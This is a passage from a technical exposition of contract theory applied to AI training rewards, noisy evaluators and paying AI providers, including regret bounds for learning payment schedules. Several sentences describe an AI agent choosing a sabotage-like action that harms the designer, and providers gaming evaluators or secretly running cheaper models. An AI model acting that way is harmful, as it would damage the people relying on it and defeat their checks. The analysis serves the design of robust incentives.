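Reward in training costs the designer no money, so a limit on its size matters more than the average payment. Inducing effort requires a payment of $1/(3J)$. If no payment can exceed 1, the designer cannot induce effort once $J$ falls below 1/3, as in the last row. Under such a cap, equal increases in the false-pass and false-fail rates are equally harmful, since they lower $J$ by the same amount. When there are more outcomes, a cap can also reduce what the designer gets. *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (2024) gives an example in which the designer gets 3/4 with unrestricted payments and at most 1/2 with capped ones.

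Noise raises the average payment here only because negative payments are banned. Dividing the surrogate reward for a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 by 3 gives 0.381 for a pass and −0.095 for a fail. With these payments, the agent still finds effort just worthwhile, and the average payment is back to 0.30, as with a perfect evaluator. The designer can lower both payments by another 0.1, which reduces the average payment to 0.2, exactly the cost of the effort. Harris and Raviv (1979) proved a general version of this result, that monitoring a risk-neutral agent's action brings no gain.

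Economists usually rule out negative payments because workers rarely agree to pay their employers. Training rewards can be negative, and the default settings in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment include a reward of −1.0. The part of the theory that applies most directly to training is therefore that the gap between the rewards for a pass and a fail has to grow in proportion to $1/J$, as it does in the surrogate reward.

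### When another signal helps

A designer with an imperfect evaluator may want to add a second one. Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for an imperfect signal to improve a contract that already depends on the outcome. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb write that under this condition, the informativeness principle, a signal has value if and only if it changes the likelihood ratio. The signal adds nothing if the outcome already contains all of the signal's information about the agent's action.

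Suppose the designer in our example adds a second checker with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first checker's given the output's quality. An output passes both checks with probability 0.733 if the agent makes an effort and 0.271 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio rises from 2.02 for a single pass to 2.70 for two. The best schedule pays 0.433 for two passes and nothing otherwise, and the average payment falls from 0.395 to 0.317.

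Requiring a pass from both checkers rejects more good outputs (the TPR falls to 0.81) but accepts far fewer bad ones (the FPR falls to 0.04). Rewarding a pass from either checker would accept more good outputs but also more bad ones, and would raise the average reward to 0.49.

A noisy checker is useless to a designer who already knows the true quality of every output, because effort affects the checker's verdict only by changing the output's quality. But evidence about how the agent worked could still help. If carefully written programs tend to come with sound explanations, an explanation provides evidence of effort beyond the program's correctness.

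Holmström's agent is risk-averse. If the agent is instead risk-neutral and payments can't be negative, a signal can change some likelihood ratios and still be worthless. For example, suppose a tool tells the designer whether a failed program was a near miss. If near misses have a likelihood ratio below 2.02, the best schedule still pays only for passes, so the tool doesn't help the designer.

### Paying a fixed share

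The linear program needs every cost and probability as an input, and its solutions can look strange. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives an example with six outcomes worth 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for which the best schedule pays about 0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04 and 0. The agent earns nothing for the best outcome and almost 4 for a slightly worse one, so it would make its work slightly worse if it could.

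A linear schedule avoids this by paying the agent a fixed share $\alpha$ of each outcome's value. The agent then maximises $\alpha R_i - c_i$, where $R_i$ is the average value of action $i$. In the three-action example, the agent moves from idling to moderate effort at $\alpha = 1/4$, which leaves the designer three quarters of 4. It moves to high effort at $\alpha = 1/2$, which leaves the designer half of 6. The designer keeps 3 in either case, compared with 3.5 under the best schedule.

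The loss from using a linear schedule can be much larger. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* proves that with $n$ actions, the best schedule can earn the designer up to $n$ times as much as the best linear one. A version of the construction behind this bound has three actions with average values of 1, 100 and 10,000 and costs of 0, 98.01 and 9,997.02. Under a linear schedule, the designer must give up 99% of the value to induce the second action and 99.99% to induce the third, and so keeps 1 whichever of the three actions is induced. The third action creates a net value of 2.98, and an unrestricted schedule can capture nearly all of that.

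Linear schedules are far from the best only if there are many actions and a huge spread in both the actions' average values and their costs. This is because the worst-case ratio is limited by the number of actions and also grows no faster than the logarithm of either spread. A model writing programs has an enormous number of possible actions, so the bounds based on the spreads are probably the useful ones there.

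Two other results favour linear schedules. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) assumes that the agent will accept an action slightly short of its best one, which is a more natural assumption for a trained policy than an exact best response. Some linear schedule then secures the designer a constant fraction of the greatest possible net value, and the fraction depends only on the size of the shortfall. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) proves that linear schedules are close to the best when the designer is sufficiently uncertain about the agent.

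### Actions the designer doesn't know about

Carroll (2015) gives a different reason to pay a fixed share. He assumes that the designer knows some of the actions available to the agent, but that the agent may have any number of others. He proved that a linear schedule is best if the designer judges each schedule by its worst result over all these possibilities.

The reason is that a linear schedule ties the agent's gain to the designer's. Suppose a known action has average value $R_0$ and cost $c_0$. The agent will take an unknown action with value $R$ and cost $c$ only if $\alpha R - c \ge \alpha R_0 - c_0$. Since $c$ is at least zero, $R$ must be at least $R_0 - c_0/\alpha$, and the designer keeps at least

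$$(1-\alpha)\left(R_0 - \frac{c_0}{\alpha}\right).$$

For high effort in the three-action example, where $R_0 = 6$ and $c_0 = 2$, a share of about 0.58 gives the highest guarantee, 1.07. The schedule that pays 3 for the top outcome, which is worth 7, guarantees less. The agent's known actions earn it 0.5 after costs under that schedule. If it discovers a zero-cost action that produces the top outcome slightly more than one sixth of the time and the worthless outcome otherwise, it switches because the new action earns it slightly more than 0.5. The designer is then left with about 0.67.

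In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) objects that Carroll's result assumes no action could severely harm the designer. AISI says we shouldn't exclude such actions, corporate sabotage for example, when the agent is an AI system. Suppose the three-action example also had a free action that produces the outcome worth 7 nine times in ten and a loss of 100 otherwise. With a share of 0.58 and no negative payments, the agent would earn about 3.6 from it on average, more than twice what it earns from high effort after costs. The designer would lose about 7.3 on average.

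Negative rewards would remove this problem if the evaluator noticed the loss, because the agent would then bear a share of it. Errors in the verdict weaken the theorem in a similar way even without disasters. If the designer sets the agent's reward to a fixed share of the surrogate reward, the agent receives that share of true quality on average, as a linear schedule requires. This holds only if the error rates are the same for actions the designer has never seen, and an unknown action may attract the agent because the evaluator wrongly passes it.

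### Risk, and work that nobody measures

A risk-averse agent dislikes variation in its payment, so noise gives the designer a reason to weaken incentives. Economists usually trace the analysis to a 1987 paper by Holmström and Milgrom, which proved that linear contracts are the best ones in a particular dynamic setting. In the usual textbook version, the agent chooses an effort $e$ at a cost of $ke^2/2$, and the designer sees $e$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The agent receives a salary plus a share $\alpha$ of what the designer sees. It responds with effort $\alpha/k$, and the risk costs it $r\alpha^2\sigma^2/2$, where $r$ measures how much it dislikes risk. The share that maximises the total value to both parties is

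$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + r k \sigma^2}.$$

For example, if $rk = 0.5$ and the grader's noise has a standard deviation of 2 ($\sigma^2 = 4$), the best share is 1/3. Averaging four independent judgements cuts the variance to 1 and raises the best share to 2/3. Without noise, the agent should receive the full marginal value of its effort.

Standard training algorithms maximise average reward, so they are risk-neutral in this sense. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how large a training reward should be. Noise instead harms training by making updates less reliable.

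Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper on agents with several tasks seems more relevant. Suppose an agent is willing to work ten hours for a flat salary and divides them as the designer asks, spending five on making a program correct and five on making it readable. The program's value to the designer is the product of the hours spent on each, or 25. If the designer can measure only correctness and adds a small bonus for it, the agent spends all ten hours on correctness and the value falls to zero. The designer does better with no bonus, even if the measure of correctness is perfect.

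In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how his work moved from narrow models of pay for performance to models of employees with many tasks, in which firms also rely heavily on non-financial instruments. In training, the penalty for moving away from the original model plays a somewhat similar role to those instruments. A flat reward leaves the model as it was, including any habit it has of writing readable code. When the reward depends on test results, the penalty discourages the model from losing that habit.

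### Statistical contracts for AI services

A customer who pays for text by the token cannot easily tell which model produced it, so a provider can save money by secretly running a cheaper one. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) applies the hidden-action model to this problem. The agent is the provider, its actions are the models it could run, and an automatic evaluator scores the text. The customer knows how often each model gets each score but doesn't know the provider's costs, only that the best model costs at most $b$ more than the cheapest.

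Their main theorem treats the payment schedule as a statistical test of whether the text came from the best model. A false positive is a payment for text from a cheaper model, and a false negative is a missed payment for text from the best one. Write FP and FN for the rates of these errors, with FP taken for the cheaper model that is hardest to tell apart, and let $\text{TP} = 1 - \text{FN}$. The lowest possible average payment that works for all costs within the bound is

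$$\frac{b}{1 - \text{FP}/\text{TP}},$$

with the test chosen to minimise FP/TP. The smallest possible maximum payment is $b/(1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN})$, with the test chosen to minimise the sum of the errors.

In the effort example, paying for a pass is a test for effort with FP = 0.41 and TP = 0.83. With $b = 0.2$, the formulas again give 0.395 and 0.476. These error rates describe how well the verdict indicates the agent's action, so they are worse than the evaluator's own, which describe how well it indicates quality. Even with a perfect evaluator, FP would be 0.3 here, because an agent that makes no effort still produces good work 30% of the time.

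Saig and colleagues calculated payment schedules from benchmark results for open models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, assuming the customer wants the largest. They estimated each model's cost from its energy use. On two coding benchmarks, MBPP and the harder HumanEval, not knowing the costs raised the payment by just under 15%. Payments were larger on MBPP because the models' pass rates were closer together.

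They also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10, and considered only schedules in which a higher score never earns less. With known costs, the schedule with the lowest average payment paid \$4.19 per million tokens on average and at most \$10.60. The schedule with the lowest maximum paid \$4.73 on average and at most \$6.16. When the costs were unknown, the lowest average rose by 15% to \$4.82, and the lowest maximum rose to \$6.63. (The paper gives the second rise as 1.7%, but its figures imply about 8%.) The schedule with the \$6.63 maximum paid nothing for the lowest scores, a base rate for the middle ones and extra for the highest.

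These are calculations from existing scores, and no provider responded to the payments. They also assume the score distributions are known and fixed, although a provider could tune a cheap model to score higher with the evaluator.

### Buying a better evaluation

So far the evaluator's accuracy has been fixed. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer pay for a better evaluation after seeing a rough one. The designer announces in advance which rough results will trigger the better evaluation and what each final result will earn.

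Their first test used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts. The provider could run GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The free signal was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters, and an inspection compared the answer with a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo, at the price of human annotation. They valued an answer that beat the reference at \$2. Under the best contract, the customer inspected only short answers, and paid \$0.47 for a short answer that beat the reference and \$0.03 for any long answer. This led the provider to run GPT-4o and left the customer \$1.00 on average, 14% more than the best contract that didn't let the customer choose which answers to inspect. Without inspections, it wasn't worth it for the customer to induce the provider to run GPT-4o, so the provider could gain from inspections too.

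Their second test used success rates on SWE-bench for six OpenAI models, with GPT-5 as the model the customer wanted. The customer ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When the extra tests were cheap, the best policy was to run them if both of the first two passed. At a higher price, the best policy was to run them if both failed, and at a still higher price, it was never to run them. When they varied the number of tests at each stage, the best combination for their data was three at first and 17 later. They treated each test result as independent, so these figures don't account for faults that several tests share.

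Saig and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could game a signal like length. They consider unit tests much safer, since it is generally very hard to pass them without a correct program. This seems too optimistic for small test suites, because the buggy sorting program passed all three of its tests.

Inspection can cost the designer everything it stands to gain. In one of their examples, an action costs the agent 1 and produces 2 for the designer, but only an inspection costing 1 can reveal whether the agent took it. The designer pays 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, and keeps nothing. Finding the best contract can also be hard. They give fast algorithms for cases with few actions or with independent evaluations, but prove that in general even approximating the designer's best result to within a constant factor is NP-hard, so a fast method is unlikely to exist.

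Random inspections can be much cheaper. If the designer in the example inspects 1% of the time and pays 100 when the inspection finds the work done, the agent still earns 1 on average. Inspections cost 0.01 on average, so the designer keeps 0.99. Inspecting less often and paying more always improves on this, so there is no best contract unless something limits the payments. Saig and colleagues obtain a best contract by requiring that an inspection can only reduce the agent's pay, or by not letting the designer commit to a probability of inspection. In training, a reward of 100 in 1% of episodes has the same average as a reward of 1 in every episode, but its variance is 99, and most groups of eight attempts would contain no reward.

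## Learning an unrestricted payment schedule from outcomes

A designer who knows neither the agent's costs nor its outcome probabilities cannot set up the linear program for the best schedule and has to learn that schedule by trial and error. Unless a rule such as a fixed share narrows the search, the number of rounds needed grows very steeply with the number of outcome categories.

### The protocol

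From here on $t$ counts rounds, and $f = (f_1,\dots,f_m)$ stands for the payment schedule. The designer knows the number of categories $m$, the number of rounds $T$ and the value $v_j$ of each category. Values and payments lie between 0 and 1. Each round has four steps:

1. The designer posts a schedule $f_t$, using everything seen so far.
2. An agent arrives. Its costs and outcome probabilities, together called its type, may differ from the last agent's, but all types come from one fixed distribution.
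3. The agent takes its best response, which the designer doesn't see.
4. The designer sees the outcome category $j$, receives $v_j$ and pays the amount posted for $j$.

Write $P_j(f)$ for the probability of category $j$ when the designer posts $f$, averaged over types. The designer's expected profit and regret are

$$u(f) = \sum_{j=1}^m P_j(f)\,(v_j - f_j), \qquad R_T = T\,\sup_f u(f) - E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(f_t)\Big].$$

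Researchers call $R_T$ the Stackelberg regret, after a model in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The comparison schedule is evaluated on the behaviour it would have caused, not on the behaviour the designer saw under other schedules.

Learning an unrestricted payment schedule is hard even for a designer training one system. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025) points out that the known lower bounds hold for a single agent of unknown type. The difficulty comes from having to learn which outcomes each hidden action leads to, rather than from differences among agents.

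### Where profit jumps

In the earlier example, the evaluator is perfect, and effort costs the agent 0.2 and raises the chance of a good output from 0.3 to 0.9. The agent makes the effort if the payment for a pass is at least 1/3. At a payment of 0.33 it doesn't, and the designer's profit is $0.3 \times 0.67 = 0.201$. Raising the payment by 0.01 to 0.34 induces the effort and nearly triples the profit, to $0.9 \times 0.66 = 0.594$.

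Suppose the designer tests only multiples of 0.1. The multiple nearest to the best payment of 1/3 is 0.3, which is slightly too low and yields 0.21 instead of 0.6. The next multiple up, 0.4, yields 0.54. A grid is good enough in this case because paying slightly too much lowers the yield only a little.

With more categories, rounding up is no longer safe. Suppose a system writes a correct general program only if a full pass earns at least 0.35 more than a partial pass. Payments of 0.21 for a partial pass and 0.60 for a full pass meet this condition. Rounding both up to the next tenth gives 0.3 and 0.6, a gap of only 0.3, so the system goes back to its shortcut. Rounding the partial-pass payment down to 0.2 would have worked, but the designer doesn't know which gap matters. With many possible actions, there may also be several such conditions that require opposite roundings.

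### Zooming in on good schedules

Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan (2014) were the first to study this learning problem, in *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets*. Their designer is a requester on a site like Amazon Mechanical Turk, who adjusts bonus payments as workers arrive and leave. They treat the problem as a multi-armed bandit, the standard problem of choosing repeatedly among options whose average rewards are unknown. Each payment schedule is one option, so there are infinitely many options.

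Their algorithm, AgnosticZooming, describes a schedule by the step in pay from each category to the next better one, and divides the space of possible steps into cubes, or cells. In each cell it posts only two schedules, the one with all the smallest steps and the one with all the largest. If $V^-$ and $P^-$ are the average value and payment at the low corner, and $V^+$ and $P^+$ those at the high corner, then profit within the cell varies by at most

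$$(V^+ - P^-) - (V^- - P^+).$$

In the effort example, this "virtual width" is 0.87 for payments between 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.09 for payments between 0.4 and 0.5. The first cell contains the jump, so the algorithm needs to split it further. It splits a cell once the estimated width clearly exceeds the sampling error. To choose which cell to try next, it uses an upper-confidence rule, which adds a bonus to each cell's average result so far and picks the cell with the highest total. The bonus shrinks the more often a cell is tried, so the designer drops a poor cell only after trying it often enough to be fairly sure it is poor.

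The bound on the width assumes that, for any two actions an agent could take, one is at least as likely as the other to reach each grade or better. This assumption fails if a risky action produces both more perfect results and more total failures than a steady one. The schedules must also never pay less for a better outcome, although the best schedule sometimes does. Ho and colleagues measure regret only against a list of candidate schedules, such as those that pay in whole cents, and leave open how far the best candidate might fall short of the best schedule overall.

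### A safe direction

Zhu and colleagues removed these restrictions in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*. They found that the designer can always move from the current schedule $f$ towards the value vector $v$ without losing much. When the designer moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, payments rise most for the categories with the largest margin $v_j - f_j$, so the agent's response, if it changes, shifts towards categories on which the designer earns more. The only loss is the extra payment, which is at most $\alpha$. In the effort example, this direction is upwards.

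A small sideways error $r$ on top of the move adds a loss of at most $2\lVert r\rVert_\infty/\alpha$, where $\lVert r\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in any single payment. The schedules that can safely replace $f$ therefore form a narrow cone that opens towards $v$. Zhu and colleagues cover the space with such cones, which takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(2m-1)}$ schedules for an error of order $\varepsilon$. They then run an upper-confidence rule on these schedules. The regret is of order $\sqrt{m}\,T^{1-1/(2m+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors.

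A uniform grid can work if it is very fine, so they also seem to go too far in writing that its error can be arbitrarily large. If a designer moves a fraction $\sqrt{h}$ of the way towards $v$ and then rounds to the nearest point of a grid with spacing $h$, the loss is at most about $2\sqrt{h}$ by their own lemma. Guaranteeing a loss of at most about 0.1 requires a spacing of 0.0025, or about 400 levels for each payment.

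They also gave a lower bound of order $T^{1-1/(m+2)}$, which no method could beat on every problem. Dütting and colleagues present the two bounds as the state of the art. A preprint from September 2026 improves the upper bound and disputes part of the proof of the lower bound.

### Coordinates in which profit is smooth

*Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) proves that, with $m$ categories, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order $T^{m/(m+1)}$ for every fixed $m \ge 2$, up to logarithmic factors. For two categories, this lowers the upper bound from $T^{4/5}$ to $T^{2/3}$. The method searches over coordinates in which profit has no jumps, rather than over payments.

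They begin by removing one dimension. Payments of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give the agent the same reasons to act as payments of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, and the second schedule saves the designer 0.2 every round. The designer can therefore restrict the search to schedules whose lowest payment is zero, and only the $m-1$ differences between payments matter. (The shift could change which action an indifferent agent picks. Ai and colleagues get around this by nudging the schedule slightly towards $v$ and then letting the nudge shrink to zero.)

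Next comes an argument from revealed preference, the economists' term for inferring what someone wants from what they choose. Suppose an agent picks an action with outcome probabilities $p$ and cost $c$ under schedule $f$, and one with $p'$ and $c'$ under schedule $g$. Since each choice was at least as good as the other under its own schedule,

$$p\cdot f - c \ge p'\cdot f - c' \qquad\text{and}\qquad p'\cdot g - c' \ge p\cdot g - c.$$

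Adding the two cancels the costs and leaves

$$(p - p')\cdot(f - g) \ge 0.$$

If the designer raises the payment for a single category, the probability of that category can stay the same or rise, possibly in a jump, but it cannot fall.

For pass/fail rewards in training, this inequality implies that the widest permitted gap between pass and fail is the best schedule if the designer loses nothing by giving larger rewards and cares only about how often the system succeeds. The designer then has nothing to learn. There is still a schedule to learn if there are three or more categories and a cap on rewards, or if the designer has some other reason to keep rewards small, such as the risk of pushing the policy too far from the original model.

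The third step combines the payment differences, written $x$, with the outcome probabilities that they induce, written $Q(x)$. Both have $m-1$ entries, because the last probability follows from the others. Their sum,

$$z(x) = x + Q(x),$$

is the Minty coordinate, named after the mathematician George Minty. For the effort example, $x$ is the payment for a pass and $Q(x)$ is the chance of a pass.

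| Payment for a pass | Chance of a pass | Minty coordinate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.201 |
| 0.34 | 0.9 | 1.24 | 0.594 |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 1.40 | 0.450 |

The two middle rows differ by 0.01 in payment but by 0.61 in the Minty coordinate. The coordinate jumps wherever the agent's behaviour jumps, so a large change in profit no longer comes from a small change in the coordinate.

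This holds in general. For two schedules with differences $x$ and $y$,

$$\lVert z(x)-z(y)\rVert^2 = \lVert x-y\rVert^2 + \lVert Q(x)-Q(y)\rVert^2 + 2\,(Q(x)-Q(y))\cdot(x-y),$$

and revealed preference makes the last term zero or positive. If two Minty coordinates are close, then both the payments and the responses must be close. Profit depends only on those two things, so it can differ by no more than a constant times the distance between the coordinates.

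### Searching without knowing the responses

The designer doesn't know $Q$, so can't calculate the Minty coordinate of any schedule. But each of a coordinate's $m-1$ entries must lie between −1 and 2, so the designer can lay a grid over that region and assign each grid point a small procedure, which Ai and colleagues call a simulator. A simulator posts real schedules and adjusts them until the payments and the observed outcomes add up to its target.

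For a target $z$, it begins with all payment differences at zero. After its $n$-th call, it updates

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - \frac{x_n + X_n - z}{n+1},$$

where $X_n$ has a 1 for the category that occurred and 0 elsewhere, and then moves the result back into the permitted range if necessary. Take a target of 1.3 in the effort example. The first payment is 0. If the output fails, the next payment is 0.65. If the next two outputs pass, the payment falls to 0.533 and then to 0.475. In the long run, it settles at 0.4, where the agent passes 90% of the time and $0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3$.

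Some targets match no schedule. In the example, no payment has a coordinate of 1.2, because the coordinates jump from 0.63 to 1.23 at the threshold. A simulator with this target raises the payment whenever the agent shirks and lowers it whenever the agent works, so the payment hovers around 1/3. For the coordinates to average 1.2, the agent must work about 94% of the time, which gives an average profit of 0.578, compared with the best possible 0.6. The target is about 0.033 below the upper coordinate, and a fixed payment that far below the threshold earns only 0.21. This tolerance for near misses seems to be the main practical difference from a grid over payments, where a near miss can lose most of the profit.

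An upper-confidence rule then decides which simulator to run in each round. The others are paused and keep their current payments. A simulator's results change as it adjusts, so the bonus has to allow for that as well as for chance. Ai and colleagues prove that after $n$ calls, a simulator's average shortfall against a schedule with Minty coordinate $z^*$ is at most a constant times

$$\lVert z - z^*\rVert + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

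up to logarithms, and that this holds at every $n$ at once with high probability. The rule can therefore stop and restart a good simulator without losing the guarantee.

A grid with resolution $\varepsilon$ has about $K = \varepsilon^{-(m-1)}$ points. Missing the best coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ adds $T\varepsilon$ to the total loss, and dividing the rounds among $K$ simulators adds about $\sqrt{TK}$. Both terms equal $T^{m/(m+1)}$ when $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(m+1)}$. With three categories and 10,000 rounds, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and each term is 1,000, ignoring constants.

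The proof allows any number of actions and any mixture of agent types, and the categories don't need to be ordered from worst to best. But it requires the designer to see the category itself, because profit alone isn't enough for the update. It also requires agents to respond to a given schedule in the same way throughout, including how they break ties.

### Why no method can do much better

For the lower bound, Ai and colleagues construct a set of problems that look almost alike. One category is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1. In the baseline problem, the agent has many actions to choose from, and the designer can earn at most 1/2 under any schedule.

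Each alternative problem lowers the agent's cost for one action by $\varepsilon^2/(16(m-1))$. The agent then switches to that action in one small region of schedules, where the designer's earnings can exceed 1/2 by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Everywhere else, the agent behaves as it does in the baseline problem. There are about $\varepsilon^{-(m-1)}$ such regions, and they don't overlap, so trying a schedule in one gives no information about the others.

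Even in the right region, the outcome probabilities differ from the baseline by only about $\varepsilon$. Telling two probabilities apart when they differ by $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations. Checking all the regions therefore takes on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{m-1}} = \varepsilon^{-(m+1)}$$

rounds. A designer with fewer rounds will probably miss the right region in at least one of the problems and lose an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ per round, which again gives a regret of $T^{m/(m+1)}$.

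The number of actions in the menu is exponential in $m$, and the actions don't resemble anything a language model does. The result therefore shows that no method can be faster on every problem, but it gives little information about a typical one. Rates improve when the problem has more structure. For example, *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) proves a rate of $T^{2/3}$ when agents have only two actions.

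### Two ways of counting outcomes

The older lower bound appears to contradict the new upper bound. Zhu and colleagues state that no method can have regret below order $T^{3/4}$ with two categories, but Ai and colleagues give a method with regret of about $T^{2/3}$ for the same case.

Most of the conflict comes from counting. The main text of the older paper uses $m$ for the total number of outcomes. In the proof, each action has $m$ outcomes of positive value and one extra "null" outcome worth nothing, which makes $m+1$ in all. If $M$ is the true total, then $m + 2 = M + 1$, and the stated bound becomes $T^{1-1/(M+1)}$. This is exactly the new rate. (Ho and colleagues also leave the null outcome out of $m$, so exponents from different papers aren't directly comparable.)

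Ai and colleagues also report a gap in Zhu and colleagues' older proof when there are more than two outcomes in total. Like the newer proof, the older one lowers the cost of one action by some amount $\Delta$ and then describes the region of schedules in which the agent picks that action. Zhu and colleagues check one payment at a time and conclude that the region is a box. But at one corner of the box, the action is worse for the agent by $\Delta$ on each of the $M-1$ payment differences. With three outcomes, it is worse by $2\Delta$ in total, while its cost is only $\Delta$ lower, so the agent picks another action and the proof doesn't establish the designer's gain at that corner.

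With two outcomes, there is only one payment difference, so the problem doesn't arise. With more than two, Ai and colleagues define the region by the sum of the disadvantages instead of checking each one separately. The corrected exponent therefore depends on their preprint, not on the older proof.

### From rates to rounds

A regret of $T^{m/(m+1)}$ is an average shortfall of $T^{-1/(m+1)}$ per round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an average shortfall of $\delta$ takes $\delta^{-(m+1)}$ rounds.

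| Outcome categories | Rounds for a shortfall of 0.1 | Rounds for a shortfall of 0.05 | Rounds for 0.1 under the older upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^3$ | $8 \times 10^3$ | $10^5$ |
| 5 | $10^6$ | $6.4 \times 10^7$ | $10^{11}$ |
| 10 | $10^{11}$ | $2 \times 10^{14}$ | $10^{21}$ |

At a shortfall of 0.1, each extra category multiplies the number of rounds by ten. A designer who splits "pass" into "pass" and "pass with clean code" may get a better schedule, but has one more payment difference to learn. Since a round in training covers many episodes, even the number of rounds in the middle row is impractical for most purposes. If each round took an hour, a million rounds would take 114 years.

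The constants are too large for the table to serve as a forecast. The upper bound includes a cubed logarithm, which is about 19,000 with two categories, $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The bound is then far above 2,000, the maximum possible loss in 1,000 rounds. The number of simulators is also much larger than $\varepsilon^{-(m-1)}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the construction uses 30 simulators for two categories and about 13 million for five, and it runs each one once before repeating any.

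The lower bound is loose in the opposite direction. In the hard problems its proof uses for two categories, the guaranteed gain from finding the right region is less than 0.0004 per round, so the proof can't show that a designer needs 1,000 rounds to come within 0.1 of the best schedule. Together, the two results do establish that halving a small shortfall takes about $2^{m+1}$ times as many rounds in the worst case.

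### When the categories are verdicts

The theorem assumes that the designer sees each category and knows its value. If the categories are a fallible evaluator's verdicts, the designer still sees each one but doesn't know what it is worth, because a pass has no fixed value.

A designer who values each output at 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail can learn the wrong schedule. In the effort example, with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.2 (so $J = 0.5$), the output passes 65% of the time with effort and 35% without. The designer must pay 2/3 per pass to induce effort, which averages 0.433 per round. The true profit is then $0.9 - 0.433 = 0.467$, compared with 0.3 for paying nothing. But a designer who counts passes sees a profit of $0.65 - 0.433 = 0.217$ with effort and 0.35 without, so they will learn to pay nothing and lose 0.167 of true profit per round.

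The surrogate reward corrects this if the error rates are known and are the same for every action. Ai and colleagues don't treat noisy verdicts, so the argument here is derived from their theorem and isn't their own result. The designer replaces the values 1 and 0 with the surrogate rewards from earlier, $(1-\text{FPR})/J$ for a pass and $-\text{FPR}/J$ for a fail. These equal true quality on average, and the average payment doesn't change, so the designer's expected profit is the same under every schedule. A method with low regret on the surrogate therefore has low regret on true quality. In the example, the surrogate values are 1.6 and −0.4. They average $0.65 \times 1.6 - 0.35 \times 0.4 = 0.9$ with effort and 0.3 without it, which match the true quality in each case.

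The surrogate values span a range of $1/J$, while the theorem needs values between 0 and 1. Adding $\text{FPR}/J$ to both values raises the profit of every schedule equally and leaves regret unchanged. Measuring values, payments and the agent's costs in units of $1/J$ then restores the range. In the original units, payments may now go up to $1/J$, and the regret bound becomes

$$\frac{1}{J}\,T^{2/3},$$

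again up to constants and logarithms. An average shortfall of $\delta$ takes $(J\delta)^{-3}$ rounds. For a shortfall of 0.1, this is 8,000 rounds at $J = 0.5$ and a million at $J = 0.1$. With more than two grades, the same argument works with the inverse of the confusion matrix, and the range of the resulting surrogate values takes the place of $1/J$.

A designer who doesn't know the evaluator's error rates can't compute their profit. Suppose again that 65% of outputs pass at a payment of 2/3 and 35% pass at no payment, so the designer pays an average of 0.433 per round when offering the payment. If the evaluator has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.2, the payment raises the share of good outputs from 0.3 to 0.9 and is worth making. With a perfect evaluator, the same pass rates mean that the payment raises the share only from 0.35 to 0.65, which isn't enough to justify it. The verdicts have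 the same distribution in both cases under every schedule, so the designer can't tell the cases apart, however many rounds they run. Whatever share of rounds they induce effort in, they lose at least 0.074 per round on average in one of the two cases, so their regret grows in proportion to $T$.

A rough estimate of the rates can also change which schedule looks best. The designer weighs value against payment, and a wrong $J$ puts the values on the wrong scale. For tasks that are as hard to check as to do, Ho and colleagues suggest giving the worker a batch that includes a few instances with known answers and basing the payment on those instances.

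## Restrictions that make a schedule faster to learn

Learning an unrestricted schedule has a worst-case regret of order $T^{m/(m+1)}$, so with five outcome categories it takes about a million rounds to reduce the shortfall to 0.1. A designer can often learn a schedule in far fewer rounds by considering only simple schedules, making assumptions about the agent, or collecting better data than one outcome per round. As before, the rates omit constants and logarithms and assume the designer knows what each outcome is worth.

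### A fixed share

A linear schedule has only one unknown, the agent's share $\alpha$. Zhu and colleagues prove in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* that the lowest achievable regret against the best linear schedule is of order $T^{2/3}$, regardless of the number of categories. Their method tries evenly spaced shares and picks among them with an upper-confidence rule.

This works because overpaying is safe. Let $R(\alpha)$ be the average value of the agent's work at share $\alpha$. By the revealed-preference argument, a larger share never leads the agent to less valuable work, so

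$$(1-\alpha-\varepsilon)\,R(\alpha+\varepsilon) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,R(\alpha) - \varepsilon.$$

A designer who sets the share $\varepsilon$ too high therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$. Dütting and colleagues call this a "safe" direction. Setting the share too low is not safe, as the effort example showed. On a grid with spacing $\varepsilon$, the first share at or above the best one loses at most $\varepsilon$, and the grid has only about $1/\varepsilon$ points.

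The full bound is $2T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$. The average shortfall per round is therefore at most 0.048 over a million rounds, but could be as high as 0.76 over the 80 rounds of Agarwal and colleagues' run.

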